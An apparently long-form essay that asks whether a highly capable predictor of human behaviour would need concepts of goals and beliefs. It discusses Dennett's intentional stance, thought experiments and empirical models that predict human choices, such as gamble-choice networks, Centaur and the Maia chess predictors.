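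McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others. They cannot yet rank the interpretations of a system. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, contrasts this work with that of Orseau and colleagues, who assume that we already have well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. It doubts that we can in principle distinguish agents in that way. If this is right, a perfect predictor could not discover that people are devices, because there would be no such fact to discover. The predictor could interpret people as agents or decline to, as it could with a thermostat. People still count as agents under this approach, along with almost everything else.

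### What a reference frame contains

Abel and colleagues argue that every measurement of a system's agency requires a reference frame made up of four commitments. The observer has to decide where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, what principle determines whether it is meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting.

Abel and colleagues call the choices of boundary and goal, discussed earlier, arbitrary, along with the choices of what counts as the source of an action and what counts as adapting. They contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over, and use a result from Kenton and colleagues to show that the source of an action can depend on which variables are in the model. Similarly, a system that always gives the same response to the same input adapts if we count any change in its output, but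 not if we count only changes in the rule that connects inputs to outputs. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of a frame to later work.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a related difficulty. It lists levels of agency that include pursuing a goal, switching between goals and generating new ones, and an observer's interpretation may depend on which level it assumes. In the gridworld test, for example, the triangle that changed balloons was an agent only if agents could switch goals. The paper adds that predicting behaviour with the intentional stance does not explain the mechanism that causes that behaviour, and it prefers an account of how a system initiates its own actions.

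In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Brett Kagan and colleagues disagree with Abel and colleagues that agency depends on a frame. They think this would make agency a matter of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. They also worry that judging by behaviour leads people to attribute agency, and with it moral responsibility, to systems that only mimic it. Their own condition concerns how a system processes information. The simplest systems pass on their input, perhaps scaled and with some noise. More complex ones have a memory and transform their input by a fixed rule. Only systems whose own activity changes their rule can be agents, though Kagan and colleagues don't consider this sufficient for agency.

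Whether people meet this condition depends on what we count as the rule. Experience changes the strength of the connections in their brains. We can count that strength as part of the rule, which then changes as a person learns, or as part of the person's memory, on which the fixed laws of chemistry and physics operate. A Martian that worked from particles would naturally do the latter, and so would class people as systems with fixed rules. Kagan and colleagues' criterion therefore seems to need a frame as well.

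Their objection also confuses being relative with being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but once we have chosen the track, anyone can measure the speed and be wrong about it. Agency could be relative to the variables in a model in the same way. This is uncomfortable for ethics, because it seems wrong that someone's responsibility for an action should depend on which variables an observer chose.

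### Keeping the frame fixed while the predictor improves

A definition can depend on the chosen frame without depending on the observer's ability. Suppose the neighbour and the Martian agree on a boundary (the commuter's skin), four options (leave early, leave at eight, call a taxi or stay at home) and one target (being at her office by nine). The neighbour has watched her for a month, so his estimate of her MEG score is rough. The Martian can simulate thousands of mornings and calculate the score almost exactly. Both are estimating the same number. The test by Kenton and colleagues likewise depends on what she would do if the trains changed, which the neighbour has to guess and the Martian can find out.

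The agent-device posterior gives different answers to these two observers because its frame includes their knowledge and computing power. If we required both observers to use the same short list of devices, as in the gridworld experiment, the Martian would get the same answer as the neighbour. Dennett's claim that the intentional strategy objectively works similarly needs an agreed standard of success that doesn't depend on what else the observer can do.

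This makes the verdict on people independent of the predictor's ability only if the predictor doesn't choose the frame. Abel and colleagues don't settle how to choose one, but suggest that Dennett's view could become a rule for picking the frame that predicts or explains best. If the frame is chosen for prediction alone, the verdict depends on ability again. The neighbour would choose a frame with buses, trains and offices in it, because he can't predict anything without them. The Martian can predict everything from particles, and in a frame of particles it may find no decisions. It could still calculate the neighbour's verdict if he told it which variables to use. Whether it would find them on its own depends on whether it has any use for them.

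## Whether a predictor without goal concepts would reinvent them

McGregor and Chrisley argue that even an observer who started with only physics would come to need something like the concepts of goal and belief. They imagine an "ultra-scientist" who reasons well about matter and causes but cannot think of the things she studies as having minds. Psychologists often use the Sally–Anne test to check whether a child understands other minds. Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, Anne moves it to a second box, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she returns. Young children tend to point to the box the marble is in now. McGregor and Chrisley say the ultra-scientist "doesn't even fail" this test, because she doesn't know what "look for" means. If someone asked her which box the Sally object will move towards, she would say she hasn't observed it enough to know.

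### Reasoning back from the end

The ultra-scientist studies the blob described earlier, which in over 90% of trials ends up under the chute the ball falls from. The ball always falls within five seconds. For each trial she has only four records: which chute the ball fell from, when it fell, where the blob finished and the blob's top speed. She has never seen the blob's path, but she wants to predict which side of a line between the chutes the blob will be on after three seconds.

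Suppose the line runs midway between the chutes, which are 10 cm apart, and the blob has never moved faster than 2 cm per second. If the blob will be under the left chute at five seconds, at three seconds it must be within 4 cm of that chute, because it has only two seconds left to get there. The line is 5 cm from the chute, so the blob must already be left of the line. At one second, it could be as far as 8 cm from the chute, so it could be on either side of the line.

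McGregor and Chrisley call this temporal interpolation. It resembles working out the shape of a curve from its two ends. A mechanistic forecast would start from the blob's present state and apply a rule for how the blob moves from one moment to the next, but the ultra-scientist has no such rule.

They also calculate how reliable the method is. They assume that half of all releases are of a kind that normally sends the ball left, that the ball takes its normal chute 99% of the time, that the blob finishes under the ball 90% of the time, and that a blob heading right cannot finish on the left. After a "left" release, the blob can head right only if it fails to match the ball, which happens in at most 10% of all trials, or if the ball itself goes the wrong way, which happens in at most 1%. In the worst case, all these failures fall in the half of the trials with "left" releases:

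$$P(\text{blob goes left} \mid \text{"left" release}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{0.10 + 0.01}{0.5} = 0.78$$

The forecast is right at least 89% of the time, averaged over both kinds of release. The ultra-scientist can calculate this figure without any record of which way the blob has set off in the past.

The ultra-scientist has now predicted the blob's behaviour from its outcome, much as the neighbour predicts that the commuter will leave early because she will be on the 8.25. But the ultra-scientist hasn't had to attribute anything like a belief to the blob. A force similar to magnetism could be drawing it to the ball. Someone who could reason only in this way would fail the Sally–Anne test. Sally usually ends up holding her marble, so they would expect her to go to the box that now contains it.

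### A magnet in a closed box

McGregor and Chrisley then add some details that the ultra-scientist knew all along. The slope is inside a lead-lined box whose front closes shortly after the ball starts to roll. The box hangs from a few cables in a vacuum chamber, so what happens inside after it closes is unlikely to affect the blob. She releases the ball in a way that reliably sends it to the left chute, waits for the box to close, and then switches on a magnetic field that diverts the ball to the right chute.

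Her records show that the blob finishes where the ball does, so simple interpolation predicts it will go right. But she believes that causes act only through whatever lies between them and their effects, so anything that influences the blob must first reach its surface. The magnetic field changes nothing at the surface or inside the blob, so the blob should move as it would without the field. She predicts it will go left, to the wrong chute, and McGregor and Chrisley suppose she is right.

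To make this prediction, she has to imagine a situation that doesn't exist, in which the magnet is off and the ball comes out on the left, and work out what the blob would do there to finish under the ball. The imagined situation works like a false belief, and finishing under the ball like a goal. In general, she expects a system to do whatever would bring about its usual outcome if its surroundings were the most typical ones compatible with everything that has affected it so far. This is very close to the ordinary rule that people do what would achieve their goals if their beliefs were true.

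The concepts the ultra-scientist has reinvented are thinner than ours, and they also seem to fit the rolling rock that McGregor and Chrisley used against Dennett. Suppose someone stretches a net across the foot of the slope while the rock is rolling down. An observer who can't calculate the bounces predicts that the rock will keep coming as if the slope were clear, and could say that it "believes" the way is clear. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best one. The blob differs from the rock because its destination changes with the ball's, and a person's destination changes with timetables, phone calls, the weather and much else. To separate people from rocks, she would need a further test, such as Bennett's condition that the episodes have nothing in common except the goal.

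Her version of belief also lacks something that matters for predicting people's mistakes. McGregor and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Both statements describe the same state of the jar, so they count as the same belief if a belief is defined as a situation the system acts as if it were in. McGregor and colleagues think that the form in which people hold a belief matters for explaining people's delays and errors, and that the McGregor framework would need substantial additions to represent it.

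### When is it the most practical way?

McGregor and Chrisley give two conditions that they claim are sufficient for this kind of reasoning, though they allow that simpler ones might do. First, the system must behave in a way that tends to bring about some later outcome. Second, the most practical way to predict what it does in the meantime must be to infer it from both the starting conditions and that outcome. The second condition depends on the observer, so it may not hold for a superhuman predictor.

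An observer could do without the blob's goal in two ways. An observer who knew how the blob worked could calculate its path forwards, and would predict the magnet trial correctly without imagining the magnet switched off. An observer who could easily see which releases send the ball left could describe the blob's behaviour in terms of the release alone, as explained earlier.

A person's surroundings are the equivalent of the rugged slope. The odds calculated earlier for "agent" and "device" took a person's inputs as given, but a forecaster at seven in the morning has to predict those inputs too. Suppose a predictor has a perfect model of the commuter's brain but only a rough model of the city. It doesn't know when the bus will come, who will phone her or whether it will rain. It can still predict that she will be at her desk by nine, and work back to where she is likely to be at half past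 eight. So even with a perfect model of her brain, the predictor would meet McGregor and Chrisley's condition when predicting where she will be, but not when predicting which hand she will use to open the door.

If simulating a morning takes little computation, however, the predictor could instead simulate a million possible mornings and count how many have the commuter on the train at half past eight. Goal-like reasoning is then the most practical method only where there are too many possibilities to simulate. Nozick's Martians, who can calculate both the commuter and the city around her, never face too many possibilities when they only want a forecast.

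### Blocked vents, Doritos and heroin

Steiner's argument in *Humans aren't agents* suggests that a better predictor would lose goal concepts even if it started with them. His example is a thermostat that seems to want a warm house until someone blocks the upstairs vents. After each such change we have to revise our description of its goal, until we are saying that it "wants" to raise its output signal whenever the input voltage is below the voltage set by the dial. By then the word "wants" adds nothing, and we might as well describe the thermostat with physics.

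Steiner describes people in the same way. Once there are Doritos as well as fruit, "he wants fresh fruit" has to become "he wants things that taste good". If someone pumps heroin into a person's brain, that person will act as if he wants more heroin, and to predict this we have to talk about anatomy and chemistry instead of his tastes. Steiner thinks the first model failed because the environment changed and took it outside the range where it works, not because Doritos satisfy the person's true values better than wild berries do. If every extension of the range makes the best model less agent-like, a far more capable predictor, which could handle a wider range than we can, should end up with a model less agent-like than any of ours.

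But his examples don't all support the same conclusion. "He wants things that taste good" covers both the fruit and the Doritos. It still describes a goal and is no longer than the model it replaces, so this change improved the goal-based model without making it more mechanical. Blocked vents defeat the thermostat because it has one sensor and one output. A person who found the bedroom cold would check the vents, so the account of what that person wants would still hold. Dennett's richer thermostat, which could see people shivering and buy its own fuel, would also be harder to fool.

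Heroin is the case that best supports Steiner, because it changes the person directly instead of reaching them as information. A goal-based model can't predict what a chemical will do to someone's wants, so a predictor would need chemistry for that. Once the new want exists, though, the predictor could use goals to forecast much of what follows, since an addicted person may plan, travel and lie to get the drug.

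How much unusual circumstances matter depends on how common they are. In the earlier illustration, the goal-based model lost about 0.627 bits per choice. If one choice in a thousand happened in circumstances where the model is always wrong, its average loss would rise only to about 0.632 bits, so someone who forecasts ordinary life has little reason to abandon it. A predictor that had to forecast people's behavior in circumstances nobody has ever been in would have much more reason to abandon the model.

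The goal-based model can also predict what follows some unusual events. Dennett imagines the US Secretary of State announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like this has happened before, but anyone can predict dozens of consequences. The President would confer with the Cabinet and relieve him of his duties pending investigations, journalists would report it, and readers would write letters to the editor. Dennett doubts that any practical extension of physics or biology could predict these events. A method like the Martians' could, but only because it isn't limited to practical extensions.

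In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 summary of Dennett's position, Rohin Shah argues that the intentional stance's past success in predicting an AI system doesn't by itself explain why it should keep working in very different circumstances. The post's author replies that we can ask for a goal-based model that carries over to new circumstances, but that building one requires further assumptions about how the system works inside. If so, a predictor that has to handle unprecedented cases will need some knowledge of the mechanism, whether or not it also uses goals.

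A superhuman predictor could use more than one kind of model. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) points out that much human action comes from habits built up by past rewards rather than from rational planning, and reports that people allow for this when they predict each other. If ordinary people can combine goals with habits, a superhuman predictor could combine both with chemistry.

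### Predicting people who have theories about people

A commenter under Steiner's post replied that a good model of humans also has to predict the humans who make models. If people simply reacted to stimuli by fixed rules, the commenter argued, no group of them would spontaneously write a book about control theory, the study of systems, like thermostats, that keep some quantity near a target. On this argument, a model good enough to predict its own invention must treat at least some humans as agents.

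Steiner offered two counterexamples. The first is a model of a person's microscopic parts, which would predict the book along with everything else. The second is a psychological model in which several parts, sometimes reinforcing each other and sometimes conflicting, together play the role that "wants" play in an agent model. Such a model might reproduce everything people say about their wants even though no single part of it represents wanting. The commenter granted that the microscopic model would work given enough computing power, but held that no human without some concept of agency could use physics to predict that humans would invent physics. That may well be true of humans, but as the commenter acknowledged, it doesn't show that a predictor that could easily run exact simulations would need the concept.

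A predictor of people can hardly avoid the fact that they talk about wants all the time. A footnote in *Grokking the Intentional Stance* suggests that even a system able to model us as collections of cells would understand that we model ourselves and each other as agents. But a predictor can know that people use a concept without using it itself, just as a historian can predict what an astrologer will advise without believing in astrology. An exact simulator would not even need to know that people use the concept, because it could predict the sound waves of "she wants to catch the 8.25" without knowing what the sentence means.

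Shah's summary of the same post adds an argument that applies even to an exact simulator. A system usually can't model itself in full detail, so it makes sense for it to use the intentional stance as an approximate model of itself. This gives some support to Dennett's claim that intelligent beings must apply the intentional stance to themselves. No computer can run a complete simulation of itself faster than it runs, so the predictor needs a rougher way to forecast its own behaviour. But the rougher model needn't include goals. It might record only how long various calculations take and how much memory they use. Even if it does include goals, they are the predictor's own, and it would still need a reason to attribute goals to us.

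### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

Steiner's psychological model faces another difficulty, which the commenter illustrated with Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. A person might use parts of their own brain to imitate parts of someone else's mind, but they couldn't predict a cleverer person this way. They would have to be as good at chess as Kasparov to work out, by imitating his thoughts, that he would win. But if they know that he wants to win and is very good at chess, they can predict that he will win without predicting any of his moves.

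The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sets out the point more fully in *Belief in Intelligence*, where he asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than some lesser grandmaster. For any position he would guess the same move from both players, because he can only look for the best move he can find himself. But he can predict the kind of position in which the game will end. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict a single turn, yet he is sure that they will arrive. He would be just as sure if the friend lived in another part of the city and made different turns. He only has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, drives competently and knows the way.

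As with the ultra-scientist, the end is predictable but the path isn't. Commenters under the post doubted that this was remarkable. One pointed out that if you set a thermostat to 20 degrees, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely without knowing when the heating will come on. All control systems have this feature, so it doesn't show that the system is intelligent. Another commenter mentioned a pinball, which ends up in the hole whichever way it bounces. Someone replied that the probabilities of the separate bounces are enough to work out where the ball will finish, whereas probabilities for each of Kasparov's choices wouldn't tell us who wins.

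The reply holds for Yudkowsky's probabilities, which are the same for both players and so make the game look even. But a predictor that had the correct probabilities for each player's moves in every position could simulate the game thousands of times to estimate each player's chance of winning. If it could simulate both players' brains exactly, one run would be enough. For a predictor that can run such exact simulations with little computation, knowing that Kasparov wants to win would only make the prediction slightly faster.

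Predictors without that ability have another alternative to the goal-based model. As the commenter who raised Kasparov conceded, statistics can predict his victory without any account of what he wants. The usual chess rating formula, for example, predicts that a player rated 400 points above an opponent will score about 91% of the available points, without using any information about their moves. But ratings assume that both players are trying to win. If someone had bribed Kasparov to lose, his rating would still predict a win, while an observer who knew what he wanted would predict a loss. So goals help most when circumstances have changed and there is no record of similar cases.

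### Planning in order to predict

Some AI safety researchers have argued that a realistic machine couldn't predict people by simulating their physics, because that would take too much computation. It would have to work out what a person is trying to achieve and use its own planning abilities to find out how they might achieve it, so it would need to be a good planner to predict planners well. Suppose a mathematician spends two weeks on a hard problem. To predict her answer, the machine may have to break the problem into parts and solve them, and it must also decide which parts are worth working on. If it chose badly, it would waste effort on calculations that didn't help predict her answer.

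Others have replied that a machine can learn to predict planners without anyone building planning into it, just as it can learn to predict the weather without a built-in module for weather. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a machine that learned to predict two weeks of mathematics might have learned to plan along the way, even if its designers never intended it to. Recognising patterns may be enough to predict a decision that someone makes in a minute. The original argument is therefore more convincing for long and original thinking than for everyday choices like catching a train.

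If it is right, predictors of limited power would have to represent people's goals in some form, since a planner needs a goal, but they might represent the wrong ones. A predictor that was good at planning but mediocre at working out what people want could predict well during training and later produce a competent plan for an objective that nobody has. A highly accurate predictor would not make this mistake.

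Exact simulation removes the need for a separate planner, because the simulated mathematician does the planning. Her simulated brain breaks the problem into parts, abandons some approaches and arrives at the answer. The predictor only has to run the simulation, and doesn't need to represent her as solving a problem. So the argument about planning does not show that a predictor would need the concept of a goal if it could run exact simulations with little compute.

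### Changing what people do

Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) argue in *Planning with Theory of Mind* that people use their understanding of other minds both to predict others and to choose how to influence them, and that choosing how to influence them requires more from the model than prediction does. They define theory of mind as a causal model of how perceptions, beliefs and desires combine to produce actions and feelings. They contrast it with statistical models, which record only which things tend to occur together.

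In an example from Ho and colleagues, Harold usually buys lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north car park this morning, but it has since moved to the south one. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north. She could reason about his false belief, but a rule such as "he goes to the last place he saw the truck" works just as well. Ho and colleagues accept that statistical models are enough for much everyday prediction, but they expect a causal model to help more in new situations. Grace might know from past experience how Harold will react if he finds no truck, but not if he finds a gorilla or his grandmother.

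Suppose that Grace wants Harold to find the truck. She knows that he uses the south door only when the truck is in the south car park, so his use of that door is an excellent predictor of where he will go. But if she urges him to use it, he will walk out of the south door and turn north, because his choice of door predicts where he goes but doesn't cause it. She has to change his belief about where the truck is, so she suggests that he look out of the south window.

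Grace's task becomes harder if she doesn't want their colleague Luke to find out where the truck is. She might announce that there are free T-shirts in the south car park, knowing that both men will believe her but only Harold wants a T-shirt. People don't normally mention T-shirts to help someone find lunch, so a statistical model of past events would be unlikely to produce this plan. The plan is much easier to find with a model that separately represents what each man believes and wants.

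An exact simulator could simulate Grace urging Harold to use the south door, find that he turns north, and try something else. It could also simulate the T-shirt announcement and find that it works. So it needs no concept of belief or desire to judge a proposed action. The difficulty is deciding which actions to simulate, because a simulator fast enough for any forecast can still be far too slow to try every possible action. Suppose Grace may say any ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000. That allows $1000^{10} = 10^{30}$ messages, and a computer that simulated a billion Harolds every second would need about 30 trillion years to try them all.

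The simulator could search more cleverly without using goals. It could start from one message, try every single-word change, which takes only about 10,000 simulations, then keep the best and repeat. This works when small changes bring Harold a little closer to the truck. It is much less useful when nearly every message leaves him walking north and failed messages don't show what a successful one would say. If Grace started from "please use the south door", no single-word change would lead her towards a message about free T-shirts.

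A record of the messages that worked would help more, if the simulator could find out what they had in common despite their different sounds and wording. Ho and colleagues note that Grace could stop Harold wanting Lebanese food by telling him the truck's food was poisoned or by filling him up with pizza. These actions are physically very different but have the same effect on where he goes. A predictor that grouped actions in this way would have a variable that served much the same function as "wants Lebanese food". It could then use the variable to look for new actions, and perhaps reuse it for other people.

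Machines that plan give this some support. Ho and colleagues report that programs that play video games can't plan more than a few steps ahead if their model of the game is too detailed. Successful programs such as MuZero learn a simplified model that keeps only the information that matters for choosing good actions. But MuZero finds its own simplifications, and the argument doesn't require a predictor's simplified model of Harold to divide his mind into beliefs and desires as we do. Churchland's doubts about folk psychology apply here too, because a different division might be better for choosing interventions.

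The evidence about humans is also limited. In brain-imaging studies, some of the same regions are active when people interpret others' actions and when they choose their own by considering what someone else will think, which fits the idea that one model serves both purposes. However, Ho and colleagues say that the experiments usually offer only a narrow range of goals and actions, so they don't involve the large searches the argument depends on.

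Even so, this reply holds up best if exact simulation takes little compute, because it depends on the number of possible actions and not on the compute needed for each forecast. It applies only to a predictor that acts on people, so it doesn't cover Nozick's Martians, who just watch as he describes them. Unlike a perfect forecaster that only watches, a machine that has to persuade, teach or help people would have a reason to represent what they want.

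An outside observer would find it hard to tell whether a predictor had reinvented goal concepts. Ho and colleagues list as an open question how to determine whether someone who correctly predicts another person's action used a theory of mind or a well-trained statistical model. For example, Grace would predict that Harold will go to the north car park whether she used her rule about the last place he saw the truck or reasoned about his false belief.

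## What today's machine predictors of human behaviour show

Psychologists and computer scientists have trained machines on millions of recorded human decisions and compared the machines' predictions with those of theories that assume people have goals. These machines are far weaker predictors than Nozick's Martians, because their data cover only what people did and what those people faced at the time. But the comparisons show how much a predictor gains by dropping the assumption that people choose according to what they value.

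### Choosing between gambles

Choices between gambles are a convenient test, because here the goal-based model is a formula. Suppose a woman can have $45 for certain or toss a coin for $100 or nothing. The toss is worth $50 on average, so she would take it if she cared only about her average winnings. Expected utility theory instead gives each sum $x$ a subjective value $u(x)$, and values a gamble with payoffs $x_i$ and probabilities $p_i$ at

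$$V = \sum_i u(x_i)\,p_i$$

If $u$ is the square root, the toss has a value of 5 and the certain $45 a value of about 6.7, so the theory predicts that she will take the $45. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, also replaces each probability with a subjective weight and counts a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Both theories are simple goal-based models, since they predict that people will usually take the option they value more.

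Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They trained neural networks to predict how often people would pick each gamble. One network could learn any utility function $u$ but had to combine utilities with probabilities as expected utility theory does. Another could also learn how to weight the probabilities. An unconstrained network, with no theory built in, received every payoff and probability of both gambles at once. The table gives the share of problems on which each model preferred the same gamble as most participants.

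| Model | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned values | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned values and weights | 82.33% |
| Mixture of classic theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |

The unconstrained network predicted best, but it beat expected utility by only 3.4 points. Its advantage was largest where one gamble was better in every outcome, and where a likely loss competed with a very uncertain alternative. Peterson and colleagues used these patterns to build the mixture in the table. It has two value functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, and small networks set the blend for each problem. If one gamble is plainly worse, the model skips the valuation and assigns a fixed probability that people will choose it anyway. The functions it learned look much like those of the classic theories, and the mixture comes within 0.7 points of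 the unconstrained network.

The models that predicted best still used subjective value, but in those models the value of a gamble depends on the other options. A person who values gambles this way may have no single ranking of them, which supports Steiner's doubt that one list of wants fits everything a person does.

Theory helps most when data are scarce. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a tournament in which teams had 210 choice problems to train on and had to predict the average choices in 60 new ones. Only one of the twenty submissions used no behavioural theory, and it came 16th. By the paper's estimate, one would have to observe 15.2 people before their average choice predicted the next person better than this entry did. The figure was 23.7 for the winner, which fed the forecasts of a psychological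 model called BEAST into a machine-learning algorithm, and 22.7 for the runner-up, which was based heavily on BEAST and used no machine learning.

BEAST departs from conventional theories of rational choice by combining a gamble's average payoff with mental simulations of how the gambles might turn out, and by assuming that people are sensitive to how often they will regret a choice. On choices made without feedback, it predicted about twice as well as prospect theory by the same measure. A model of people who want money but estimate their prospects badly can therefore beat expected utility, so beating it does not require leaving goals out of the model.

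BEAST fell behind the unconstrained network on the much larger dataset, but Plonsky and colleagues later reported that the tournament winner, BEAST-GB, outperforms deep learning models on large datasets. In the published version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), they argue for anchoring predictions in theory even when data are plentiful and the theory alone falls short.

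*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes a search for formulas that predict the choices in the large dataset well for their complexity. The search rediscovered expected utility theory and then, at a higher complexity, prospect theory, with an accuracy of 82.4%. In this modest case, a machine arrived at subjective value because it made the description short and accurate. But such a search can find only what its building blocks allow, and value is easy to find in choices between sums of money.

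### One model for 160 experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, extended the comparison from gambles to much of experimental psychology. They transcribed 160 experiments into plain text, covering 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices. Each transcript records one person's session, including the instructions, what the person saw and what they chose. They then added small components to Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained them to predict the choices. These components are equal in size to 0.15% of the model's parameters. They trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest, and also tested on experiments that were not in the training data. The table gives the log loss per response in nats, where lower is better.

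| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar planning task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling-machine task with a third machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) reports a loss of 0.44 for Centaur, which means that the model typically gave the participant's actual response a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat them in all but one of the familiar experiments.

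Centaur saved about 0.19 bits per choice compared with the specialised models, or roughly 2 million bits over the whole dataset. But its added components hold about 105 million parameters, which take up 1.7 billion bits at 16 bits each, before counting Llama itself. A strict test of the kind Orseau and colleagues proposed, which also counts the length of the model, would therefore still favour the specialised models. Hinton's network showed that this way of counting is too harsh, and Centaur did predict the choices of people who were not in its training data.

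The models that Centaur outperformed also varied widely, including prospect theory, reinforcement-learning models (which assume that people learn which options bring rewards), and an account of how people sort objects into categories, which has little to do with goals. A better interpretable theory might have done as well as Centaur. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that GeCCo, a method that uses a language model to write psychological models as computer code, has matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best handcrafted models.

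Critics objected mainly to the claim that Centaur is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour, but one without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism and could be fitted to data that have nothing to do with thinking. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly questions whether replicating human behaviour shows that the model works as people do. These would not be defects in a predictor like Nozick's Martians, who could predict what people do without modelling their minds.

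*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur forecasts each choice well when it can read the participant's real earlier choices, but that its behaviour systematically diverges from people's when it has to generate a whole session from its own choices. Binz and colleagues had run the same kind of simulation on three tasks and found a good match, so the result seems to depend on the task.

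### Does the model use the goal?

Each transcript given to Centaur includes instructions that describe the participant's goal. In one, for example, the task is to learn a rule for sorting geometric objects. If Centaur predicted people by working out what would serve that goal, its forecasts should get much worse without the instructions. Oh and Gobet cite two studies from 2025, by Xie and Zhu and by Liu and Ding, in which most of the accuracy remained when the researchers removed the instructions or left only the list of past choices. People often repeat themselves, so a model could do well by detecting, say, that someone alternates between two buttons.

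Oh and Gobet tested whether past choices alone could explain the performance, using fourteen smaller models trained on the same data. They kept the participants' choices but replaced the details of what people had seen and the feedback they had received with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training and pushed them below chance, so past choices alone cannot explain the performance. Shuffling the order of trials made a difference only where each trial depended on earlier answers.

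The models therefore use the information the experiment provides. They may not need the instructions because the rest of the transcript reveals the goal. A line like "the correct category is R" after each answer shows what the participant is trying to get right. But the result would be the same if the models had learned rules that map feedback directly to the next choice. So these experiments cannot distinguish a model that represents the goal from one that doesn't, which is the difficulty Ho and colleagues described for Grace and Harold.

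Oh and Gobet also found that extra capacity soon helps little. Increasing one family of models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters improved the loss on new participants by only 0.019 nats, whereas training on the human data improved it by about 0.19. With large enough added components, the 0.6-billion-parameter model matched their reproduction of Centaur. They interpret this as something close to a noise ceiling, the limit on any forecast due to randomness in people's responses, but acknowledge that the training method may set the limit instead. If the ceiling is real, a much more powerful predictor given only the same transcripts would do little better. To improve, it would need data on what happens inside people.

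On eighteen unfamiliar experiments, however, size mattered a great deal. The losses of eight comparable models ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one. Training on people's behaviour in one set of experiments did not guarantee good predictions in another.

Getting better at finding the right answer can make a model worse at predicting people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compiled Psych-201, a successor dataset with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions or reason correctly. The further training made predictions of people worse in almost every comparison, and the gap has grown in newer models. The gap was among the largest in reasoning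 tasks, perhaps because people rely on shortcuts that training for correct answers removes. Centaur, whose further training consisted of human choices, got better at predicting people in experiments it had not seen.

Binz and colleagues gave a model facts about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, but the effect on its predictions of individuals was close to zero. A person's behaviour in another task may be more informative. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a version of Centaur to predict a participant's choices in one experiment from their choices in another. A stable want or preference ought to carry over between tasks, while a habit formed during the first task may not.

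### Predicting a chess player's next move

Chess is the clearest comparison, because nearly everyone who plays is trying to win and machines play better than any human. A chess engine is close to a pure goal-based model, with winning as the goal.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested how often chess engines choose the move a human played. They sorted games from the website Lichess by the players' ratings into nine test sets of about 500,000 positions each. They left out the opening moves, which players often memorise, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. They also trained a network called Maia on human games to predict the next move without searching ahead. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, built a single network for all ratings and repeated the comparison. The table shows the percentage of moves each program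 predicted, using its version with the best average.

| Program | Skilled players | Advanced players | Masters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (plays to win) | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 40.4 |
| Leela (plays to win) | 40.5 | 44.5 | 48.7 | 44.5 |
| Maia (trained on human games) | 50.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| Maia-2 (trained on human games) | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 53.3 |

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. Knowing that the player wants to win, and which moves would win, makes predictions much more accurate. Maia-2 is more accurate still, leading Stockfish by 15 points for the weakest group of players and 9 for the strongest. The assumption that people do what best serves their goal therefore works best for skilled players.

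One way to try to predict human chess players better is to keep an engine's goal but limit how many moves ahead it can look. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried fifteen such versions of Stockfish, and the stronger versions predicted players' moves better at almost every level, including weak ones. Weak players are evidently not just strong players who stop calculating early, because their mistakes have patterns of their own. A goal-based model would have to include those patterns to compete.

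The newest predictor is Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Chessformer*. It predicts 57.1% of moves on a test set of 884,049 positions from fast chess games, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. The previous best, ALLIE, reached 55.9% with the help of search and more than four times as many parameters. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate current predictor of human moves. Unlike Maia-2, Maia-3 also takes the preceding positions as input, which Monroe and colleagues justify partly by arguing that players form plans.

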